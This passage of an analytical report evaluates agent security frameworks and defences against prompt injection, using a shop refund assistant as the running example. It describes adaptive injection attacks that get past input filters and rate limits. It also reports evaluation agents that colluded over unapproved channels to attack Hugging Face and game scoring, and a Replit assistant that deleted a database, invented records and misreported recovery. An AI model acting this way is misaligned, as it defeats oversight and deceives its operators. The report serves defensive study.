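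The article also describes Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a practical rule for limiting the damage from injection. An agent may have two of the three properties in Willison's lethal trifecta without human approval, but it needs a person in the loop if it has all three. The shop's assistant reads order records, takes in strangers' emails and replies to them, so it has all three even without counting refunds.

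### MAESTRO's seven layers

A team using OWASP's list of risks still has to find them in its own system. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method for finding them. Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, through the Cloud Security Alliance, because he thought older methods such as STRIDE (Microsoft's six-part classification of threats) dealt poorly with autonomy, machine learning and interactions between agents.

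A team first divides its system into seven layers, then looks for threats within each layer and threats that cross layers. It then rates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and monitors the system once they are in place. The table applies the layers to the support assistant.

| Layer | At the shop | One threat that Huang lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model that the shop buys from a supplier | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
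| 2. Data operations | Order records, refund policies and the assistant's stored notes | Someone alters the data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that turns the model's output into tool calls | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud servers that run the assistant | An intruder moves from one part of the infrastructure to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, refund logs and alerts | Private data leaks through the logs |
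| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and fraud checks across all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The assistant's contact with customers and the refund service | An attacker manipulates the assistant's goals or tools |

The method is good at finding parts of a system that a list of attacks could miss. At layer 5, for instance, the shop would ask who can read the refund logs and whether they contain customers' bank details. Searching across layers is even more valuable, because an attack rarely stays in one layer. The kettle email arrives at layer 7, the software in layer 3 turns the model's output into a refund request, and the assistant may save the false approval in layer 2.

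However, Huang does not list prompt injection among the threats under the seven layers. It appears later, in a section on types of agent, as a threat to conversational agents with few constraints, with input validation and safety filters as the mitigations. Another type, an agent that performs a specific task by calling other systems, fits the shop's assistant fairly well, but the example threat for that type is a flood of requests. A team that filled in the layers mechanically could produce a long document that omits prompt injection, the attack that costs it money.

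Layer 6 has a similar gap. Huang assumes that companies also use AI agents for security, and all the threats he lists there concern those agents. The shop's refund limit belongs in this layer, but it is ordinary code, so the list covers none of the ways it could fail, such as a developer raising the limit during a busy sale and forgetting to lower it. The method's fourth step also calls for a risk matrix but doesn't provide one, so two teams could find the same threats and rank them quite differently.

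In its agentic catalogue, OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but doesn't adopt it, partly because a formal method can put off newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers threats that aren't specific to agents. OWASP recommends that teams choose a method that suits them. For a shop with one assistant and two tools, a developer could probably trace the path from an email to a payment in an afternoon, then use MAESTRO's seven layers to look for anything missed.

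### Attack techniques, runtime rules and official guidance

MITRE ATLAS describes the attacker's steps that MAESTRO's layers leave out. Building Agentic Enterprise's *The Risks That Bite*, a chapter of an online book, says that ATLAS gained 14 techniques specific to agents in October 2025. This count is second-hand, and the current number may well be higher. The shop still needs specific rules to apply ATLAS's general mitigations.

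OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* specifies hooks for enforcing such rules. A hook is a point where the software that runs an agent lets other code inspect and control what is about to happen. If the shop's assistant requested a £90 refund, the hook would pass the amount and order number to a policy that checks for staff approval. Without that approval, the software would refuse the call before it reached the refund service. The standard also aims to make policies portable, so the shop could change the software that runs its assistant and keep its rules.

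Existing policy engines can decide whether to allow a payment. Microsoft argues that they have no model of how an agent works, and so don't define when to consult them or what information to collect first. That gap is real, but hooks control only the actions that pass through the agent's software. A thief with the assistant's key could go straight to the refund service, so the service needs to enforce the £50 rule itself.

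The standard is also new, having launched in May 2026. Its launch press release on Business Wire lists current work on enforcement, on tracing an agent's actions and on a bill of materials for agents. Microsoft's argument comes from its introduction to a different standard, the Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials and a similar purpose, so a contract that requires "ACS compliance" should give the full name and version.

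OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, dated 10 November 2026, guides people who build and defend agents. It covers secure architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. That scope makes it a better source of implementation advice than the agentic Top 10. OWASP also maintains AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities with its own set of core agentic risks, and has had to add one appendix that maps those risks to the agentic Top 10 and another that maps them to MAESTRO.

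NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. It has proposed its overlays for agents and asked the public for information, but neither gives companies a finished standard to follow. Buyers should also be careful with documents that merely appear on NIST's website, such as a set of slides by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents. A supplier that cited those slides as a NIST standard would be wrong.

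The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also issued guidance on agentic AI in May 2026. A regulator or an insurer may give weight to its official origin, but a company still has to ask the same questions about it as about any other framework, including whether its advice covers the refund tool and can be tested.

### A compromised package

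In March 2026, an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM that contained a backdoor. LiteLLM is a software package that passes requests from applications to language models, and dozens of agent frameworks depend on it. According to Help Net Security, the backdoored versions were available for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this is not the number of victims.

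The case is easy to classify, and the frameworks agree on where a LiteLLM user should look. Both OWASP lists cover it under supply chain, and MAESTRO would put it in layer 3, with effects on any layer the intruder reached next. OWASP's threat catalogue is inconsistent, because according to its introduction it adds no separate supply chain threat (the LLM list already covers one), but its table includes supply chain compromise as the last of the 17 threats. The introduction probably dates from an earlier version.

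It is less clear whether the advice would have protected the shop. OWASP recommends digital signatures on software components, but the attacker had obtained the credential that LiteLLM used to publish its releases, so a signature would have helped only if the attacker couldn't also produce a valid one. With an inventory of components, the shop could have quickly checked whether it had installed a bad version, but the inventory wouldn't have prevented the installation. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have avoided a three-hour window. However, that rule also delays urgent security fixes, and OWASP found seven agentic projects that release updates daily or more often.

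Help Net Security attributes the attack to a bot that needed no human direction after launch. This account may be unreliable, since the article describes the bot both as something people downloaded with LiteLLM and as the attacker that published the bad versions. Even if a bot carried out the attack, OWASP's entry on rogue agents might not be the right category, because the bot may have been working as its owner intended. The shop's remedy is the same whether a person or a program stole the credential.

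### Agents with no outside attacker

The second case is much harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was evaluating their cyber abilities. No outsider had hijacked them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

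For Hugging Face, the incident was an outside intrusion, which a catalogue of attack techniques such as ATLAS can describe. OpenAI needed a framework that would have helped it anticipate the risk from its own agents, and several entries that seem relevant don't cover that risk. OWASP's catalogue defines both goal manipulation and tool misuse by what an attacker does to an agent, but nobody had attacked these agents.

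Auth0, a company that sells login and identity software, summarises the entry on insecure inter-agent communication as exchanges without proper authentication or integrity, which allow someone to forge or intercept messages. In METR's account, the problem was instead that the agents could exchange messages at all. Signing and encrypting those messages would have protected them from outsiders but would not have stopped the attack. A framework needs a measure for channels that nobody approved, as well as for approved channels that somebody abuses.

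"Rogue agents" is the best match among the ten, though accounts of what it covers differ. Auth0 describes compromised agents that leave their intended scope, which suggests that somebody has tampered with them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead describe misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Their example is a 2025 incident at the software company Replit, where a coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. That incident involved no attacker either, so the broader reading fits OWASP's own example.

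OWASP's catalogue is inconsistent about whether an agent can misbehave without an attacker. In its table of threats, misaligned and deceptive behaviour arises "without direct malicious input", but the longer description of that threat begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection or a model's tendency to get around constraints. A team that read only the longer description could reasonably conclude that an agent is safe when no one is attacking it.

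Excessive agency, from the LLM list, may be more useful for preventing a repeat, because it concerns what an agent can do, whatever the cause of its behaviour. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's June 2026 report similarly argues that safety and security can no longer belong to separate teams, because the permissions that let the Replit assistant destroy data by itself are the ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. The argument holds for permissions but not for every defence, since a filter for malicious emails doesn't stop an agent from destroying data when there is no attacker.

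The Hugging Face case also shows that checking permissions on paper is not enough, because a review of the intended design would have recorded 1,200 isolated agents. An evaluator should ask how a company tests what its agents can actually reach, and whether it does so in test environments as well as the live product.

The shop could have a small version of the same problem. Suppose it adjusts its assistant to maximise customer ratings, and the assistant starts refunding people who have only asked about delivery times. Ratings go up, but the shop loses money even though every email is honest. A team that based its tests only on attacks would have no test for this. OWASP's measures for misaligned behaviour include human confirmation of risky actions, which would catch a large refund. But a series of £20 refunds would stay under the £50 limit and go through unless the shop also capped the daily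 total.

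## Testing the categories on real vulnerabilities

The Hugging Face attack did not fit neatly under any of the agentic risks, but many ordinary cases would test the categories more fairly than one unusual incident. In such a test, two people independently assign the same vulnerability reports to the framework's categories. If they often disagree, the definitions are vague or overlap. If they agree that many reports fit no category, either the framework is missing a category or those reports concern problems outside its purpose.

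### One hundred advisories

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, using GitHub security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages. They searched for terms such as "gpt" and "langchain" and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Some only mentioned LLMs in passing, so they reviewed the 133 affected packages and excluded 33 that had nothing to do with LLMs. That left 260 advisories, from which they drew 100 at random.

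Two of the researchers then independently assigned each advisory to one or more of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list, or to "miscellaneous" if none fitted. They resolved disagreements by discussion. The table gives the final counts, which add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories have more than one label.

| Risk (2025 edition) | Advisories | Most frequent overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Excessive agency (12) |
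| Excessive agency | 20 | Supply chain (12) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Improper output handling (10); excessive agency (10) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | Supply chain (8) |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Sensitive information disclosure (2); data and model poisoning (2) |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Prompt injection (10) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Supply chain (2); unbounded consumption (2) |
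| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | None |
| Misinformation | 0 | None |

The paper doesn't say how many advisories are miscellaneous, but its other counts imply that 16 to 19 are, so about one advisory in six fits none of OWASP's ten risks. The overlaps amount to 74 pairs of labels. If each of the 37 advisories with several labels had exactly two, there would be only 37 pairs, so many must have three or more. To match the published counts, those 37 advisories must have 89 to 92 of the 136 OWASP labels. The other 63 advisories have one label each. The remaining 44 to 47 OWASP labels account for most of them, and the other 16 to 19 are miscellaneous.

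Supply chain, the largest category, has a different problem. All 100 advisories in the sample concern packages that other people install, so a company that uses these packages could count every advisory as a supply chain risk, while the packages' own developers would see flaws in their code. Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, in which an attacker could use a prompt template to run code. Nobody had tampered with the package, but it appears under supply chain because a weakness in it could affect the applications built on it. The category's 44 advisories involve 37 different types of software weakness, so a developer can learn little from the label about what to fix.

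As with the agentic risks, overlapping labels can still be useful if they point to different fixes. Ten of the 12 advisories on improper output handling also involve prompt injection, but developers benefit from OWASP keeping the two labels separate. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt changed the input to a tool, and the software passed the result, unchecked, to an interface that ran commands. Checking the tool's input would have blocked the command even if the model had followed the attacker's prompt.

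The study found no advisories for system prompt leakage or misinformation, but this does not show that these risks are rare. If the shop's assistant told a customer the wrong delivery date, nobody would publish an advisory about it. Vector and embedding weaknesses had only one advisory, so three of the ten categories were essentially untested. The study also did not test the broader category of hidden context exposure, because it predates the 2026 edition.

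### Why the two agreement figures differ

Before they resolved their disagreements, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. The two statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two annotators check 100 advisories against ten risks, so each makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. Both say yes 74 times, both say no 884 times, and they disagree 42 times, with each annotator saying yes in 21 of the disagreements. They agree on 95.8% of decisions, and each says yes 9.5% of the time.

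Two people guessing yes and no at those same rates would agree on 0.095² + 0.905², or 82.8% of decisions, mostly because both would usually say no. Kappa measures agreement beyond this chance level, so it is (0.958 − 0.828) ÷ (1 − 0.828), or 0.76.

For yes-or-no decisions, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. This estimate is highest when yes and no are equally common and falls when a category is rare. Here p is 0.095, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.095 × 0.905, or 17.2%. Observed agreement is 95.8%, so AC1 is (0.958 − 0.172) ÷ (1 − 0.172), or 0.95.

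One set of decisions can thus produce both published figures. The study doesn't explain how it applied either measure to advisories with several labels, so the real decisions may have been different. But most of them must have been easy, such as whether a command injection flaw is misinformation, and agreement on easy decisions raises AC1 much more than it raises kappa.

Kappa is more useful here because an evaluator wants to know whether people choose the same category when one might apply. In the example, at least one annotator says yes 116 times, and both do so in only 74 of those cases, or 64%, which is much lower than the 0.95 alone would suggest. However, a few disagreements about a rare category can lower kappa sharply. Separate figures for each category would help with both problems and show whether the annotators disagreed mainly about supply chain.

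Even 0.76 may be higher than most teams would achieve, because the annotators used detailed instructions they had written for applying OWASP's categories. Two developers at the shop who had only OWASP's document would probably agree less often. OWASP's own incident data can't show how often people would agree, because only one person checked the labels.

### Flaws in which the model plays no part

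In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with LLMs to see whether attackers needed the model. Five security researchers labelled each vulnerability independently, then discussed their disagreements. Only 41 (1.4%) required the model to do something as part of the attack. Among those that didn't was a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a malicious model file run code as soon as someone loaded it, before the model had produced any text.

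This seems hard to reconcile with the GitHub study, in which more than 80 of 100 advisories received an OWASP label. The samples differ, and Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence, but the main reason is probably that the two teams asked different questions. Shifat's annotators looked for the risk that best described each advisory, and a flaw can match "supply chain" or "unbounded consumption" even if no model is involved. OWASP's categories are therefore broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary software security. That is convenient for a team that wants one list, but it makes counting "LLM vulnerabilities" by OWASP category misleading. It also suggests that many of the 16 to 19 miscellaneous advisories are ordinary flaws rather than evidence that the list is missing an LLM risk. An evaluator can check this in the annotated data, which is public.

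Ma's team sorted the 41 vulnerabilities by what happened to the model's output. In 20, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written, and in seven it ran a database query. In another seven, the model chose a tool or supplied its input. In four, the software displayed the model's output unsafely, and in three it made an error when parsing it.

By OWASP's definitions, the seven tool cases belong mainly under excessive agency and the other 34 under improper output handling, which the 2026 edition ranks tenth. Many of the 34 could also count as prompt injection, because an attacker first has to influence what the model writes. So the count doesn't contradict the ranking, but a team whose software runs model-generated code or queries shouldn't leave output handling until last. Just over half of the 41 cases are rated critical.

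None of this tests the categories on the kettle email, because the shop's assistant is private and its refund tool has no published version that an advisory could cover.

### What developers report

Developers also discuss problems that never reach a vulnerability database. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from GitHub and Hugging Face, covering projects linked to models that were on Hugging Face in January 2025. They trained a small language model to recognise posts about security, and it identified 312,868. Only about 0.1% of these were linked to a CVE number.

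That total is an estimate, because 13.3% of the posts the team sampled turned out not to concern security. The team removed those and analysed the remaining 753, 368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub. Hugging Face supplied less than 3% of the full collection but almost half of this sample, so the combined percentages don't represent the collection as a whole. One author assigned the codes and a second reviewed the code book. They chose not to calculate agreement because they were building categories together, not testing finished ones.

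The result was 32 types of issue in 11 groups. The table lists the six most frequent groups, and its last column gives an assessment of how each relates to OWASP's LLM list. A post can belong to several groups.

| Group of issues | Share of posts | Example | Gap in the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime incompatibility | 34.5% | A program crashes on a file type it doesn't recognise | Usually no; this is an ordinary fault |
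| Dependencies | 24.0% | A project relies on an old library with a known flaw | No; supply chain covers it |
| Code execution | 22.6% | A model file runs hidden code when someone loads it | No, but people file it under different risks |
| Deployment and infrastructure | 21.7% | Users expose more than 1,000 installations to the internet | A real weakness, but one for general security guidance |
| Memory and resources | 17.9% | A model uses more and more memory until it fails | Only if a user can cause it, and then unbounded consumption covers it |
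| External services | 16.9% | An access token allows far more than its task needs | No; established access rules cover it |

Issues with a model's output appeared in 10.8% of posts, and issues with its input, including prompt injection, appeared in 7.6%. Much of the material predates the spread of agents, so these shares may be higher today.

Nguyen, Le and Babar argue that many of the problems they found are missing from existing frameworks, including OWASP's list and Cisco's taxonomy. Their two examples are runtime incompatibility and the frequent use of pickle, an unsafe file format.

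The first example depends on their definition of a security issue, which includes any accidental condition that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Almost every crash meets that definition. A more useful test is whether someone could cause the fault deliberately, or whether it disables a defence. If an update stops the shop's assistant from starting, that is a bug. It would be a security problem if the update broke the approval check and the refund service then paid every request. A framework should cover the second case, but it doesn't need an entry for incompatible software.

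Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, including models, and loading a pickle file can run code that an attacker has put inside. The developer study found 85 reports of this kind of unsafe loading. OWASP's categories already cover such flaws, which Shifat's annotators placed under supply chain and under data and model poisoning. The reports are evidence of how common the problem is and could justify more prominent advice.

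### Older weaknesses in a new setting

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is MITRE's catalogue of the types of mistake that make software vulnerable. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (September 2026), Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues matched each of OWASP's 2025 risks to the closest traditional weakness in the CWE. They based each match on how an attacker gets in, how the system processes the input, which security boundary fails and what harm follows.

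The table lists their matches next to the weaknesses that appeared most often with each risk in the GitHub advisories, where the software's developers had recorded actual flaws.

| Risk (2025 edition) | Closest CWE entries in Singh and colleagues | Most frequent CWE entries in Shifat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Script, SQL, code and command injection; a newer entry for LLM prompts | Command injection (5); cross-site scripting (4) |
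| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of sensitive information | None with four or more cases |
| Supply chain | Code from an untrusted source; download without an integrity check | Operating system command injection (9); missing authentication (6) |
| Data and model poisoning | Weak checks on authenticity or signatures | Unsafe loading of data (4) |
| Improper output handling | Improper encoding; unsafe loading of data | Command injection (4) |
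| Excessive agency | Missing authorisation; missing authentication | Command injection (8); operating system command injection (5) |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of sensitive information | No advisories |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Observable differences in responses or timing | Only one advisory |
| Misinformation | None | No advisories |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled resource consumption; excessive iteration | Allocation of resources without limits (5) |

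The two columns agree fairly well on prompt injection and unbounded consumption but differ on most of the others. Singh and colleagues reasoned from definitions, while the advisories show which coding mistakes appeared with each risk. Unsafe loading, the weakness behind the pickle problem, is listed under improper output handling in one column and under poisoning in the other. It also appeared with supply chain risks in five advisories. A team converting its existing records into OWASP categories would get different totals depending on which column it used.

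The supply chain, unbounded consumption and improper output handling categories largely cover older weaknesses in a new setting. Developers already know how to verify a download, limit requests and escape text before displaying it. Sensitive information disclosure is partly familiar too, because an application can reveal private data through a badly designed interface. It is less familiar when a model reproduces sensitive information from its training data, since no access check has failed.

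Shifat and colleagues found no new classes of coding weakness in LLM software, but their data could hardly have revealed one. Advisories use entries from an existing catalogue, so whoever files a new kind of flaw has to pick the closest existing entry. The catalogue now has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but it isn't among the frequent matches in the advisories. Its title describes a failure to neutralise input to a prompt, which may lead developers to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, though no such fix exists if David C's argument is right.

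Singh and colleagues found an equivalent for every risk except misinformation. In their introduction, they also place excessive agency, system prompt leakage and embedding inference outside conventional web security, yet their table gives all three a CWE entry. The contradiction is clearest for excessive agency. They match it to missing authorisation and missing authentication, which would fit if the shop's refund service never checked who was calling it. But a permission check that works correctly would still approve the fraudulent refunds, so an auditor who searched the code for missing checks would find nothing wrong.

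## Testing whether the recommended mitigations work

After classifying the refund problem as excessive agency, the online shop's developers would read OWASP's advice on that risk and assume that following it makes the assistant safer. Incident records can support a framework's claim that a risk exists and matters, but it takes a test against attacks to support the claim that a recommended mitigation reduces harm.

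According to ReversingLabs, the leaders of OWASP's LLM list wrote that their central advice for 2026 is to assume the model will be fooled and limit the damage. They said this advice runs through all ten entries and that they can now back it with evidence. That evidence is the incident data used to rank the entries, which doesn't compare systems that followed the advice with systems that didn't.

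### Adding one defence at a time

Suppose the shop installs an input filter, a cap on requests and the £50 refund limit on the same day, and the kettle email stops working. The developers can't tell which measure stopped it, and they might later remove that one to save money. To find out, they could build one copy of the assistant with no defences and three copies with one defence each, then send the same attacks to all four. If an attack works on the undefended copy but fails on the copy with only the refund limit, the limit is enough to stop it. They can also start with all three defences and remove one at a time, which shows whether the other two still stop the attack. Researchers call both methods ablation.

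Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, added defences in this way to test five of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list. He built four small web servers that imitate chat applications:

- No defences.
- Refusal filter only: the server rejects any message that matches one of eight text patterns typical of known attacks.
- Budget controls only: the server limits the length of replies, permits a single model, and accepts at most five requests per second from one internet address.
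- Full set: the server has the refusal filter and the budget controls, requires a login to see the list of tools, and removes passwords and personal data from messages and replies.

A scanner sent the same 17 scripted attack requests, called probes, to several addresses on each server. It counted each vulnerable response as a finding, so one probe could produce several findings. Ten repeat runs gave identical counts.

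| Risk (2025 edition) | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The server with budget controls doesn't have the refusal filter, so the defences aren't cumulative from one server to the next, though the totals make them look that way. The filter alone removed 15 findings, and the budget controls alone removed 34.

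Maiorano concludes that excessive agency "requires the full stack", but the table can't show this. The scanner tested for this risk by checking whether an outsider could reach the list of tools without logging in. Requiring a login almost certainly eliminated those findings, but no server had the login requirement without other mitigations. The test is also very narrow. The shop could put its list of tools behind a login and still have a refund tool that pays any amount to anyone who writes in, and the scanner would report nothing wrong.

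### Why a rate limit seemed to stop information disclosure

Budget controls cut the findings on sensitive information from nine to zero, even though they don't examine what a message asks for or what a reply contains. Maiorano attributes this to the cap of five requests per second. The scanner sent its probes from one address in quick succession, and the server returned an error for every request above the cap. The probes for sensitive information take several steps, and the errors began before the step where the server would have leaked its planted secret. The cap also explains the zeros for prompt injection and system prompt leakage on that server, which can't recognise either.

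An attacker who waited a second between requests would probably have got the secret. The fraudster, who needs only one email, would never reach the cap. Maiorano warns that a company that later lifts a rate limit, for example to serve heavy users, could reopen a leak that had appeared closed in its tests.

The cap also makes it unclear whether another defence works. The server with the full set of defences has a scrubber to remove secrets from replies, but it also has the same cap, so the scrubber may have contributed nothing to its zero for sensitive information.

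This effect was large in a second experiment. When Maiorano sent several hundred attack messages in a burst, the servers with a rate limit appeared to block at least 98% of them. When he left 300 milliseconds between messages, the server with only budget controls blocked none.

### The same attacks in different words

The second experiment tested rewording. Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates, with instructions to keep the intent but avoid the original's trigger words. The refusal filter blocked 20% of the original prompt injections and 5% of the paraphrases. For system prompt leakage, it blocked 25% of the originals and none of the paraphrases.

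The starting figures are more worrying than the drops. The filter that removed every prompt injection finding in the first experiment blocked only four of the 20 originals in this larger set. It probably did better in the first experiment because its patterns matched the probes. At least five of the six prompt injection probes use a trick for which the filter has its own pattern. The zeros in the table therefore show that the filter stops attacks it was written to stop, and a company that tested its own filter in the same way would get equally good results.

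The sizes of the drops are uncertain. The 25% for system prompt leakage comes from only two attacks out of eight. The significance tests treat 100 paraphrases of 20 prompts as 100 independent attacks, which overstates the certainty. A filter that looks for trigger words was also bound to do worse on messages written to avoid them. But a real attacker can ask a model for paraphrases too, so the direction of the result is believable.

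The four servers repeat messages back or release a planted secret when a request has the right form. They contain no language model, so they can't show how often a real one would follow an injected instruction. Every injection also arrived as a direct chat message, so the tests didn't cover injections hidden in a document that the application processes later, like the one in the kettle email.

Maiorano ran the 60 templates and their paraphrases against a real Gemini model behind the full set of defences. The full set blocked exactly the same share as the filter alone, and he concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. That conclusion is doubtful because the test detected refusals only by the filter's own wording, "cannot help with that", or by an error code. If Gemini refused in other words, the test would have counted the attack as unblocked.

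### Input filters against attackers who adapt

Maiorano's paraphrases were written in advance, without feedback from the filter. An adaptive attacker sees what failed, changes the message and tries again. Studies of such attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including four filters that use a separate model to label text as safe or unsafe. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the injected text, using the filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. This attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful messages looked like routine business notices. A filter strict enough to catch them would also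 block honest messages, so the shop could leave real complaints unanswered. The filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

The fraudster wouldn't see the filter's confidence score, so these rates apply to a better-informed attacker than most shops face. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a well-informed attacker, because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns more. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls but had to write their attacks themselves, and the participants beat every challenge.

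Later tests found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on other systems. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven agents. When the attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the range rose to 30.66% to 95.41%. Against the most resistant agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, these attacks succeeded 40.57% of the time when they aimed only to change its answer, but 7.90% of the time when they aimed to change something in an application. Against an agent running on DeepSeek V3.1, attacks that aimed to change something in an application succeeded 90.03% of the time. Issuing a refund is a change of this kind, so the choice of model could help the shop a good deal, though it isn't a complete defense.

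*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On a small model, the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026) found that attacks succeeded after three to five rounds of automated revision against targets that had resisted a library of 279 prompts.

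Some filters have done better, though in tests by their own developers. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low attack success rates against an automated attacker that revised its templates. The attacker sought five templates that worked across many tasks, which is an easier test than attacks tailored to each task. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports success rates below 1% for adaptive attacks designed by people, but some injections got through when a model rewrote them.

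Filters still stop many attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) analyses a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant and revised their messages over repeated attempts. Detectors caught many messages that had already induced the model to call its email tool. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. This evidence supports OWASP's decision to keep filters but rank them below limits on what the model can do. A filter alone would reduce the refunds the shop loses to casual fraudsters, but it could still lose a lot to a patient attacker.

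### Limiting what a fooled model can do

If a model will sometimes be fooled, code outside it has to limit the damage. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine arrangements for protecting secrets from an adaptive attacker. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded used application code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits secrets that the developers know in advance, but it would not detect an unjustified refund. Preventing that requires limits on the actions the model can take.

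*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested two recommended mitigations, separately and together. The first divided the work between agents with access to different tools. The second made the agents exchange messages in a fixed format, which strips out persuasive wording. The test used 649 attacks that had all worked on a single undefended agent. With only the fixed format, 92 attacks (14.18%) still succeeded. With only the separation, two (0.31%) succeeded, and with both, none did.

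Separation was clearly the stronger measure, though the comparison overstates the effectiveness of both. Models don't respond the same way every time, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second try against the undefended agent. The attacks were also fixed, not adapted to the defenses. And a low attack success rate doesn't measure how much ordinary work the divided agents could still do. For example, removing an assistant's refund tool would prevent refund fraud but also stop it from refunding the customer with the broken kettle.

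*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports both attack success and completed tasks for Progent, which checks each tool call against rules before it runs. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a model writes them and can loosen them during a task. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office work while reading content with planted instructions. The adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to get the rule-writing model to allow it. The agent and the rule writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. All figures are averages over three runs, and the task figures come from runs under attack.

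| Application | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: Progent | Tasks completed: Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
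| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

On average, Progent cut the success of standard attacks to about a sixth, but the agent completed 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The results varied widely by application. In banking, the application closest to the shop's refunds, Progent stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked, without reducing the number of tasks completed. In the workspace application, the agent completed half as many tasks, with no measured gain in security because no attack had worked there without Progent.

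A zero like that needs checking, since an attack may fail only because the agent could not carry it out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation from a replication study that evaluators report whether the attacker's goal was feasible. Narisetty and colleagues checked this and found that the agent could achieve three of the six workspace goals when asked directly, but it ignored the planted instructions while summarising a calendar.

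The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which probably means it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to comply. In banking, though, attack success nearly doubled, from 1.9% to 3.7%. This rise of 1.8 points is larger than both standard deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3), although they dismiss it as within one standard deviation. Both success rates are low, and the test covered only eight user tasks per application.

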